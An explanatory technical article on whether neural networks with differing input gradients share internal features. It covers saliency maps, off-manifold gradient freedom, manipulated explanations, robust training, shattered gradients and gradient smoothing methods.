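# Whether neural networks with different gradients compute the same internal features

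## What a gradient shows about a network's features, and what it leaves out

A neural network computes its output through many simple numerical steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps, called weights, usually start out random, and training changes them gradually until the outputs fit a set of examples. Two networks trained separately on the same task end up with different weights but often give the same answers. Researchers who want to explain such networks ask whether both also detect the same things in their inputs, since an explanation of one might then apply to the other. They often use the gradient, which measures how strongly an output responds to small changes in the input. Two networks that give the same answers can have very different gradients. This may mean that they rely on different properties of the input, but gradients can also differ for other reasons, sometimes even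 when the networks detect the same things.

### Layers, activations and features

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant (a bias) to each sum, and usually passes the results through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs zero for negative values and leaves positive values unchanged. The numbers a layer produces for one input are its activations, and each place in the list is a unit, or neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the network as a chain of such layers and defines the representation at a layer as a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A representation therefore depends on the set of inputs, so two layers can have identical tables for one set and different tables for another.

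A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes in its activations. It is sometimes encoded by a single unit, such as one that is active only when a picture contains a curved edge, and sometimes by a direction, which is a weighted combination of several units. The readout is the part of the network that turns a layer's activations into outputs. In a network that classifies pictures, the readout produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

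### Input gradients and saliency maps

An input gradient lists the derivative of one output with respect to each input value, at one particular input, with the weights held fixed. Training uses a different gradient, which is computed on fixed inputs and measures how the error would change if each weight changed.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated the use of the input gradient with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of each weight in such a classifier is a fair measure of how much its pixel matters. Close to any given image, a weighted sum plus a constant also approximates a deep network's score, and the weights are the input gradient. To draw a saliency map, they took the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel (for colour images, the largest across the colour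 channels) and displayed the results as an image. Bright spots mark pixels where a small change would move the score most.

For a ReLU network, the approximation is exact over a small region. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* that as long as no unit switches between zero and a positive value, the network is a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient stays the same. They also show that the output of a ReLU network without biases equals the dot product of the input gradient and the input. Biases add a remainder that the input gradient does not contain. Their example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. While the unit is active, the gradient is w₁w₀, which does not depend on b₁ and does not change with small changes in b₀.

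A gradient can also be zero for an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. The function is flat above x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, even though x alone produced the rise.

A gradient also depends on which output is differentiated. Many saliency methods use a logit, but Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that logit gradients can be changed arbitrarily without changing the network's probabilities. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but it adds the gradient of g, which can be anything, to every logit's gradient. They conclude that individual logit gradients "are meaningless on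 their own". The gradient of the training loss doesn't have this problem, nor does the gradient of the difference between two logits, where g cancels. Anyone comparing saliency maps between two classifiers should therefore first check which quantity was differentiated.

### Splitting the gradient at a layer

To connect gradients with features, pick one layer of the network. Let φ(x) be the list of its activations for input x, and let h be the readout, so that

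f(x) = h(φ(x)).

Now change one input value, xⱼ, by a tiny amount. Each activation φᵢ moves in proportion to ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ, and each of those movements shifts the output in proportion to ∂h/∂φᵢ. The total effect is the sum over all the routes through the layer:

∂f/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ (∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ) · (∂h/∂φᵢ).

This is the chain rule of calculus. If J(x), the Jacobian, is the table whose entry in row i and column j is ∂φᵢ/∂xⱼ, the same statement for all input values at once reads

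∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ ∇h(φ(x)).

The Jacobian measures how sensitive the features are to the input, and ∇h measures how sensitive the output is to the features. The activations enter the gradient only as the point at which ∇h is evaluated. A saliency map depends only on the product of the Jacobian and ∇h, and many different pairs of factors have the same product.

Suppose each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, which have the same sign in every realistic input, and a network answers "yes" when its output is positive. Network A outputs x₁, so its gradient is (1, 0). Network B outputs x₂, so its gradient is (0, 1). The two networks give the same answer on every realistic input, but their saliency maps have nothing in common. This example leaves open what their hidden layers look like.

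Two networks, A and B, might both have the hidden layer (x₁, x₂), with readout weights (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. They then have the same features and differ only in how they use them. This can also happen in real classifiers that behave identically. Adding the same vector c to the readout weights of every class changes each logit's gradient by J(x)ᵀc, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the features with respect to the input, but leaves the features and the probabilities unchanged for every input.

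Network A might instead have the single hidden unit x₁ and network B the single hidden unit x₂, where x₁ = x₂ for every realistic input, as with two neighbouring pixels that always have the same brightness. The activations of A and B are then identical on realistic inputs. Their Jacobians still differ, because a derivative also covers changes to x₁ without x₂, which move the input off the data manifold, the region where realistic inputs lie. Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* uses the term "gradient multiplicity" for models that agree on infinitely many predictions but have different gradients.

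The remaining possibility is that the features differ. With the same single hidden units, x₁ could measure the shape of an animal in a photograph and x₂ the scenery behind it. If the two always indicate the same answer in the collected photographs but their sizes vary separately, B's activation can't be calculated from A's.

The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every case, so they can't show whether the networks differ in their features, their readout, or their behavior off the data manifold. Telling these apart requires the activations over a set of realistic inputs. In large networks, all three can contribute to a difference in gradients at once.

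If two functions are equal throughout some small neighbourhood of an input, their gradients at that input are equal too. So if their gradients at an input differ, their outputs must differ at some inputs arbitrarily close to it, though those inputs may not occur in practice.

### Equal gradients over different activations

The inference also fails in the other direction, because two networks with the same gradient can arrange their activations differently. Suppose one linear network has the hidden layer (x₁, x₂) and readout weights (1, 1), and another has the hidden layer (100·x₁, x₂) and readout weights (0.01, 1). Both output x₁ + x₂, so both have the gradient (1, 1) at every input. In the first network's hidden layer, the input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from (0, 0), and (0, 5) is at distance 5. In the second network's hidden layer, (1, 0) is at distance 100 and (0, 5) is still at distance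 5, so (0, 5) is now the closer of the two.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies the general form of this trick. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden layer, then by W₂ to get the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations but not the product W₂W₁, so the outputs and gradients stay the same. In the stretch above, Q multiplies x₁ by 100. ReLU networks allow a narrower set of changes. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

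Suppose the plain network has a third input value and a third hidden unit that copies it, with readout weight 0. The gradient is (1, 1, 0), the same as it would be without that unit. Only the hidden layer with the added unit encodes the third input value, and no gradient of the output, at any input, could reveal this difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this insensitivity a merit. They write that "gradients are invariant to implementation", and argue that credit for a decision should not depend on which of several equivalent sets of weights training happened to reach. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) applies the same standard to methods that measure how input values interact. It criticizes one method for examining the first layer's weights, since two networks can represent the same function with very different weights in that layer. The argument is reasonable for explaining a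 decision, but the same property removes the evidence needed to learn what a layer encodes.

A network's hidden activations can change greatly while its predictions stay the same. Braun and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants, while keeping the predicted class of every training image the same. This is a weaker condition than keeping the function itself unchanged, but they also scrambled the similarities between activations under the stricter condition. They also show that the same hidden activations can support different functions.

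These examples were constructed deliberately, and ordinary training does not vary a network's features so freely. Before it was altered, the same MNIST network had activations that reflected the digit classes. Braun and colleagues prove that when the weights of a two-layer linear network are subject to random noise, the solutions with the lowest expected error all share one pattern of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to input noise does not restrict the solutions in this way.

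There is also some evidence that gradients, averaged over the data, are related to first-layer features in trained networks. Let G be the average over inputs of the gradient multiplied by its own transpose. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) presents experiments in which, for a layer with weights W, WᵀW is roughly proportional to G, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's input. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) writes the relation for one hidden layer as W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ Gˢ, with s = ½ in its experiments, and cautions that the match is typically close but not perfect and depends on initialisation, architecture, data and training procedure.

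Training tends to produce this relationship, but not every network has it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the plain toy network scores about 0.71 and the stretched one about 0.50. Even a perfect match would not identify the individual hidden units, because rotating the hidden layer changes every unit while W₁ᵀW₁ stays the same. Averaged gradients can therefore suggest which directions in input space a trained layer amplifies, but not which units carry them.

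### Four meanings of "the same"

Much of the disagreement about whether two networks compute the same features comes from the word "same", which covers at least four claims.

The weakest claim of sameness is that the two networks give the same outputs. We can test this by running both on the same inputs. The input gradient is also evidence about outputs, since we can estimate it without looking inside the network, by slightly changing an input value and recording the change in output. Agreement on a test set may not extend to other inputs. Klabunde and colleagues warn that it can reflect easy inputs, and that inputs unlike the training data tend to reveal differences. They also note that if the outputs differ and the final layer alone cannot explain the difference, the representations must differ at some layer, but that we can't conclude anything about the representations from matching outputs.

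A second claim is that two layers hold the same information, meaning that some map converts the activations of one into those of the other. Whether this is true depends on which maps we allow. Take the hidden layers (x₁, x₂), (100·x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). If we allow any invertible linear map, all three are equivalent. If we allow only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, the third is still equivalent to the first, but the second is not. Klabunde and colleagues describe both positions in their survey: some researchers accept all invertible linear maps because the next layer could undo them, while others object that training is sensitive to such maps.

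In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trace several conflicting findings about the same pretrained models to this kind of choice. Two networks can have the same inputs as neighbours but different distances between them. The relevant evidence is activations over many inputs and tests of whether one network's readout can work from the other's layer.

One can ask instead whether the individual features match, unit by unit or direction by direction. The layers (x₁, x₂) and (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) hold the same information, yet no unit in one has a counterpart in the other. Srinivas regards features as arbitrary because an invertible transformation can make a representation unintelligible without changing what the network does. A common reply is that ReLUs act on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with units. Srinivas considers this effect an accident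 of structure and too weak a basis for interpretation. Measuring how much it helps in practice requires comparing the responses of particular units or directions across networks, input by input.

The most demanding claim is that both networks carry out the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and check the result, or it can look for duplicates. They wrote six procedures, four that sort and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy can't be used to distinguish them.

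Intervening on the activations is more informative. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All reached 100% accuracy. They then copied the activations of chosen hidden units from a run on one input into a run on another, and looked for the smallest group of units that made the output follow the first input more than 90% of the time. That group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

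That is a difference in circuits, the sets of components that perform the computation, and it does not show whether the algorithms differ. Sun and Toneva cite earlier findings that one circuit can fit several algorithms and that one algorithm can run on several circuits.

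## How networks that agree on the data can have different gradients

Each entry of an input gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in one input value while the others stay fixed. Changing one pixel in a photograph usually produces an image that no camera would take, so the training examples do little to constrain how the output responds. Two networks can therefore give the same outputs on every realistic input and still respond differently to such changes.

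### An example with two inputs

Suppose that x₂ = x₁ in every realistic input, so that the data lie on a line, and consider two networks that compute

f_A = x₁ and f_B = −9x₁ + 10x₂.

On the line, 10x₂ equals 10x₁, so f_B also equals x₁ and the outputs agree on all the data. The gradients are (1, 0) for A and (−9, 10) for B. The cosine of the angle between them is −9/√181, or about −0.67, on a scale from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions. A saliency map for A would mark only the first input value, while a map for B would mark both, the second slightly more strongly.

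Moving along the line changes both networks' outputs equally. A step of length 1 adds 1/√2 to each input value, which raises f_A by 1/√2 and f_B by (−9 + 10)/√2 = 1/√2. Each gradient is the sum of a part along the line, which is (0.5, 0.5) for both networks, and a part at right angles to it, which is (0.5, −0.5) for A and (−9.5, 9.5) for B. Only the second part differs, and it affects the output only for inputs off the line, which never occur in the data. One such input is (1, 1.1), where f_A is 1 and f_B is 2.

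Ordinary training can produce such differences. Suppose we train a linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on these data by gradient descent, starting from random weights. Because the two input values are always equal, every training step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. Training brings the sum w₁ + w₂ to 1, but the difference w₂ − w₁ keeps its random starting value. Two models with different random starting weights therefore end up with the same outputs on the line but different gradients.

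### Why large inputs leave so much freedom

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) work out the general case in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. If each input has D values and the data lie on a flat surface with d dimensions, then D − d independent directions are at right angles to the surface. For each of these directions, some weighted sum of the input values, minus a constant, is zero at every point on the surface. Adding a multiple of this expression to a network's output doesn't change the output on the data, but it can change the gradient by any amount. In the example above, the expression is x₂ − x₁, and f_B is f_A plus 10(x₂ − x₁).

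Images leave many more such directions. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If realistic images varied in only 100 independent ways, 2,972 directions would lead off the data manifold. Anders and colleagues prove that, even when the manifold is curved, for any classifier and any target map there is another function that agrees with the classifier everywhere on the manifold and has a gradient close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference per input value between the gradient and the target is at most the manifold's dimension divided by the number of input values, which here is 100/3,072, or about 0.03. They assume that the data lie exactly on a smooth surface, and they prove only that such a function exists, not that training would find it.

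Their simplest case is a loan classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so its gradient reveals the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third input. If taxes are always 0.4 times income, 0.4·income − taxes is always zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity without changing any applicant's score. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and a gradient-based explanation now attributes the score mainly to income and taxes.

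To fix this, they propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data manifold, which is identical for any two functions that agree on the manifold, such as f_A and f_B. But the manifold is hard to find. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they had to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and the computation took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

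### Shifting every logit

Classifiers have a further freedom, which does not depend on where the data lie. As described earlier, one can add the same function g(x) to every logit without changing the probabilities. The reason lies in the softmax formula,

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. It does add ∇g to every logit's gradient. Since g can vary along the data manifold as well as away from it, keeping only the on-manifold part of the gradient does not remove the effect.

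The gradient of a log-probability does not have this problem. Taking the logarithm gives log pᵢ = fᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ), and differentiating gives

∇log pᵢ = ∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ.

After the shift, the first term gains ∇g. The subtracted sum gains Σⱼ pⱼ∇g, which also equals ∇g because the probabilities add up to 1.

This protection covers only exact shifts. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a small, fast wave ε·sin(mx) to the loss changes it by at most ε, but can change each derivative by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by 10. So two networks can nearly agree at every input and still have very different gradients, unless both functions are smooth. Srinivas and Fleuret add that the loss and its gradient are close to zero for confident predictions, so small disturbances from training can dominate the map.

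### Experiments that altered the maps on purpose

In three studies, researchers tested how far they could change a network's saliency maps while keeping its predictions. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019), Heo, Joo and Moon took three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further with an added penalty on their saliency maps. In one version, they penalized high scores on the pixels that had originally ranked highest, using maps from Grad-CAM, a method that combines the activations of a late layer with the gradients at that layer. By their criterion, the manipulation succeeded on 96.0% to 99.9% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

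Heo and colleagues also checked whether the altered network had started to rely on other parts of the image. They disturbed parts of each image in the order of importance given by a map, and measured how much the prediction worsened. When they used the original map's order, the curves for the original and altered networks were almost identical. The altered map's order worsened predictions less than a random order did, in both networks. This suggests that the altered network still used the same parts of the image and that its new map was wrong. But the test uses only outputs, not hidden activations, and the extra training may have changed the features as well.

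Two networks with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, so Anders and colleagues set a stricter condition. They trained a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on each image while making its saliency map look like the number 42. The resulting maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2%. When they kept only the on-manifold part of each map, the two networks' maps looked alike again, which indicates that most of the change was off-manifold. Here too, they compared outputs and maps but not hidden layers.

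In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) changed the input image and kept the network fixed. In one example, a barely visible change to a picture of a dog gave it the saliency map of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was about 0.001. Because the maps came from the same network, they can't differ because of a difference in features between networks. The paper did not report how much the hidden activations changed.

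Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation. The gradient is at right angles to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so where this surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot. In a ReLU network, the bends come from units switching on or off. To compute the map, they replaced each ReLU with softplus, a rounded version given by (1/β)·log(1 + exp(βx)). They prove that the possible change in the gradient's direction is at most proportional to β, and lowering β restored the original maps.

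### Ordinary networks and BlockMNIST

Networks that nobody has manipulated can also have misleading gradients. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that input values with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient in a trained network. It then makes two datasets, one that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. It trains a new network on each dataset, and the score is the top-k% network's accuracy minus the bottom-k% network's. A positive score means the pixels with large gradients carry more usable information about the class. A random ranking would score zero on average.

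The results for standard networks varied between datasets. Scores were positive for a small network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but no better than random at most values of k for one trained on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, scores were negative whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. Shah and colleagues also tested networks made robust by adversarial training, in which the training images carry small changes chosen to cause errors. These networks had positive scores on all four datasets. The pattern was the same for gradients of the loss, so the logit shift can't be the cause.

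DiffROAR measures which pixels help a newly trained network, and these may not be the pixels the original network used. The BlockMNIST dataset avoids this problem because the informative part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

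Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the block without the digit almost never changed their predictions, so both kinds based their answers on the digit. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights places where other images have their digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients of standard networks highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues also prove that, on a simplified dataset, a very wide network with one hidden layer can classify with the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients at every place where a signal might appear.

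Leakage does not require a difference in the features' values on the data. Take inputs with five values, of which one is 1 or −1 and the other four are 0, and let the sign of the nonzero value determine the class. One network has the features x₁ to x₅ and adds them up. A second network first passes each value through the function

s(x) = 2·ReLU(x − ½) − 2·ReLU(−x − ½),

which turns −1, 0 and 1 into −1, 0 and 1. The features of the two networks are then identical for every input in the dataset, and so are the outputs. But s is flat around 0, so the second network's gradient is 2 at the nonzero value and 0 elsewhere, while the first network's gradient is 1 at all five. If the nonzero value is 1 and we lower every value by 0.35, the first network's output drops from 1 to −0.75, which is the wrong class. The second network's output drops to 0.3, which is still right. Adversarial training with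 changes of this size would favour the second network. In a similar experiment with ten input values, Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training did remove the leakage. They did not compare the hidden activations of their standard and robust networks, however, so whether those features match is unknown.

### How robust training restricts the gradient

The simplest form of robust training adds a penalty on the squared length of the input gradient. This length splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part:

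‖∇f‖² = ‖∇f_on‖² + ‖∇f_off‖².

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that a network needs some on-manifold gradient, because its output has to change from one realistic input to another, but that it can reduce the off-manifold part without making any prediction on the data worse. So although the penalty treats all directions alike, it should remove mostly the off-manifold part.

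In the two-input example, every linear model that fits the data has an on-manifold part of (0.5, 0.5), with a squared length of 0.5. The full squared length is 1 for f_A and 181 for f_B. Of the models that fit, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ has the smallest squared length because it has no off-manifold part. A light penalty on squared length would push both models towards it. A heavy penalty would also shrink the on-manifold part and make the predictions worse.

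Srinivas and colleagues also prove that a network's gradient lies along the manifold exactly to the extent that its output is insensitive to off-manifold noise. For very small random noise, the off-manifold share of the squared change in the output equals the off-manifold share of the squared gradient, which is 50% for f_A and 99.7% for f_B.

To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of robustness training at many strengths, and estimated the data manifold with an autoencoder. With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold than to on-manifold noise. As the training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At still greater strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

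Srinivas and colleagues then compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that can be used to estimate how to change an image to make it more typical of its class. The match was best at intermediate strengths of robust training, where the networks were both accurate and relatively insensitive off the manifold. This result helps explain why the saliency maps of robust networks often look meaningful to people. However, the diffusion model is only a stand-in for an ideal classifier, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of why robust training has this effect.

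An earlier experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret bears more directly on whether networks with different gradients use the same parts of the input. They trained one network in the usual way on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and another with a gradient penalty. The standard network's accuracy was 78.0%, and the penalized network's was 76.6%. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured the standard network's accuracy. Replacing the pixels chosen with the penalized network's gradients reduced that accuracy less than replacing those chosen with the standard network's own gradients. The two networks thus seem to have relied on similar pixels despite their different gradients, though they may have computed different features from those pixels.

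Work from 2026 supports the link between robustness and readable gradients but also indicates its limits. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct images like those it learned from, and reports that these gradients generally had more recognizable structure in more robust networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the region of inputs that the network assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly higher for the most robust ones. This does not contradict the 2023 results, because it concerns whole regions of input space and not gradients at real images, but it suggests that even after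 robust training, much of a network's off-manifold behaviour does not match how natural images vary.

Robust training does not protect every kind of saliency map from manipulation. Heo and colleagues altered the Grad-CAM maps of an adversarially trained network while keeping its accuracy and robustness. The manipulation may work because Grad-CAM depends on the activations and gradients at a hidden layer, which can change even when the function from input to output does not.

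### Are features as arbitrary as gradients?

Srinivas argues that gradients and features share the same problem. Training rewards only a network's outputs, but interpretation relies on its internals, and many different internals can produce the same behaviour. The proposed solution for gradients is to train networks to be robust and smooth. Srinivas suggests a similar approach for features, using smoothness constraints or restrictions on the architecture, but leaves open which constraints would work.

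A reader who replied under the post accepts the overall premise but thinks it matters more that two models agree "nearly everywhere of interest" than that they agree at infinitely many points. On this view, gradients measure behaviour in regions that nobody cares about, so one can change them without anyone noticing. This explanation fits f_A and f_B, the loan classifier, and the maps shaped like the number 42, but not the logit shift, which can also change gradients along the data manifold.

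The reply is less reassuring if the inputs of interest might change. If the tax rate in the loan example rose from 0.4 to 0.41, the added term would no longer be zero. It would subtract 10 points from the score for every unit of income, whereas income originally had a weight of only 0.1. The odd gradient would have correctly indicated how the classifier would behave under the new rate.

The reply also does not address the argument about features. When two functions have different gradients at an input, their outputs must differ somewhere nearby, so a constraint on the function can reduce the difference in gradients. But two networks can have different hidden activations on realistic inputs while computing the same function on every input, as with the stretched hidden layer (100·x₁, x₂). Such networks are equally smooth and robust to changes in the input, so no constraint on the input-output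 function can favour one over the other. Narrowing down the features requires a constraint on the internals, such as the random noise in the weights that Braun and colleagues studied in linear networks.

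## How units that switch on and off make gradients noisy

Most of the differences described so far came from directions in which the data never vary. ReLU networks also have erratic gradients for another reason, which affects realistic inputs too. Each hidden unit switches on or off depending on the input, and a switch changes the gradient abruptly even when the unit's activation hardly changes. Two networks with almost the same features can therefore have quite different gradients for the same photograph.

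### Small changes in features, large changes in the gradient

A ReLU unit multiplies its weighted sum z by a gate that is 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise. As long as no unit switches, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix and adds constants, so the whole network is linear and reduces to one matrix and one set of constants. Inputs that set the same gates to 1 form a region of input space, and the gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions.

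Suppose that x₁ measures the upper half of an edge in a picture and x₂ the lower half, and that a network adds them up:

f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

At the input (1, 0.01) both gates are open and the gradient is (1, 1). If we lower x₂ by 0.02, the second gate closes and the gradient becomes (1, 0). The output falls only from 1.01 to 1, and the hidden activations go from (1, 0.01) to (1, 0), but the lower half of the edge disappears from the saliency map. This happens because a unit contributes its full weight to the gradient whenever it is on, however weakly, and nothing when it is off.

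Two networks can also have nearly identical activations but different gradients. If network A uses ReLU(x₂ + 0.01) for the lower half of the edge and network B uses ReLU(x₂ − 0.01), these activations never differ by more than 0.02. Yet at (1, 0) the gradient of A is (1, 1) and that of B is (1, 0). In this toy case the gradients disagree only when x₂ is within 0.01 of zero, but a large network has so many units that some are likely to be near their threshold for almost any image.

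Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping into the Black Box*, attributes much of the noise in saliency maps to this switching. Some units are slightly above their threshold without detecting anything important in the image, and they add irrelevant directions to the gradient. Some units that do matter are slightly below their threshold, and the gradient leaves out their directions. Ordinary training does little to correct this because the output is continuous, so two neighboring regions give the same output at their boundary however much their gradients differ. Satkiewicz concludes that noisy gradients probably hide a more regular decision rule and are not evidence that the network relies on patterns meaningless to people.

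### Shattered gradients

Gradients get noisier with depth, at least in untrained networks. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built networks with one input value, one output and 200 ReLU units per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighbouring inputs had similar gradients in networks with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

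They explain this by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over all the routes through the network, where each route contributes the product of its weights if every unit along it is on, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random, different routes are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are correlated only through the routes that are open for both. Assume that each input turns on half the units in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Then half of the units that are on for the first input are also on for the second, and the share of open routes that the inputs have in common halves at every layer. The correlation after L layers is

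1/2ᴸ,

which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and less than one in 16 million for 24.

Residual networks, or resnets, lose this correlation much more slowly. Their skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the gates. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that in a resnet with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's sums to a standard mean and spread, the correlation falls roughly as 1/(β√L), where β scales down the gated part of each layer. For 100 layers they predict a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. They also compared networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10 images. The pattern of similarities between gradients quickly disappeared with depth in the plain networks but was still visible at 50 layers in the resnets.

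The theory applies to the random weights at the start of training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds. Their assumption about the gates also holds only on average and with batch normalization. Without it, many units in a deep network are on for every input or off for every input. The result also concerns two inputs to the same network, not two different networks. Still, if a network's gradient at one image is a poor guide to its gradient at a similar image, then comparing two networks' maps for a single image gives weak evidence about either network.

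### Averaging over nearby inputs

One remedy is to average the gradient over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, as SmoothGrad (2017) does. FusionGrad adds noise to the weights as well.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input smooths the abrupt switch between an open and a closed gate. If we add noise to x₂ in the edge example, the second gate is open for some copies and closed for others, and the second component of the mean gradient is the share of copies for which it is open. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.1, the averaged gradients at (1, 0) are (1, 0.54) for network A and (1, 0.46) for network B. Without noise, they are (1, 1) and (1, 0), so averaging removes most of a disagreement that did not reflect a real difference in features.

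Smoothing does not reduce the off-manifold differences discussed earlier. The functions x₁ and −9x₁ + 10x₂ contain no gates and each has a constant gradient, so averaging does not reduce the difference between their gradients. If two networks' gradient maps become similar after smoothing, unit switching is a plausible cause of the original difference. If the maps stay different, the cause could be the features, the readout or behaviour off the data manifold.

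### Semantic pullbacks

A later version of Satkiewicz's paper, written with Roberto Corizzo and Marcin Pietroń, softens the gates directly, without averaging over noisy copies. They call the method semantic pullbacks. It starts from the matrix that the network applies at a given input. If Wₗ holds the weights of layer l and Gₗ(x) is a diagonal matrix with that layer's gates, this matrix, called the effective operator, is

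W(x) = G_L(x) W_L ⋯ G₁(x) W₁.

Biases fit into the same formula if we treat them as weights on an extra input that always equals 1. Let u be an output direction, such as the one that picks out the "dog" score. The score is uᵀW(x)x, and the pullback is W(x)ᵀu, which gives the weight of each input value in that score.

The pullback and the gradient can differ. By the product rule, differentiating uᵀW(x)x gives the pullback, W(x)ᵀu, plus a second term for how W(x) changes with x. In a ReLU network, the gates are constant within a region, so the second term is zero and the pullback equals the gradient. Smoother units such as SiLU, which multiplies z by a gate σ(z) that rises gradually from 0 to 1, make the two differ. At z = 1, the pullback uses the gate's value, 0.73, while the gradient uses the unit's derivative, 0.93, which is larger because a small increase in z also opens the gate further.

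The plain pullback of a ReLU network is the gradient, so it is equally noisy. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń therefore replace the hard gate with Φ(z/τ), the probability that a standard normal variable is below z/τ. The temperature τ sets how gradual the gate is, and they use 0.6 for ReLU units. They use the soft gate only in the backward pass, when carrying u back to the input. The forward pass keeps the hard gates, so the activations and predictions don't change. By contrast, the softplus method of Dombrowski and colleagues changes the function the network computes.

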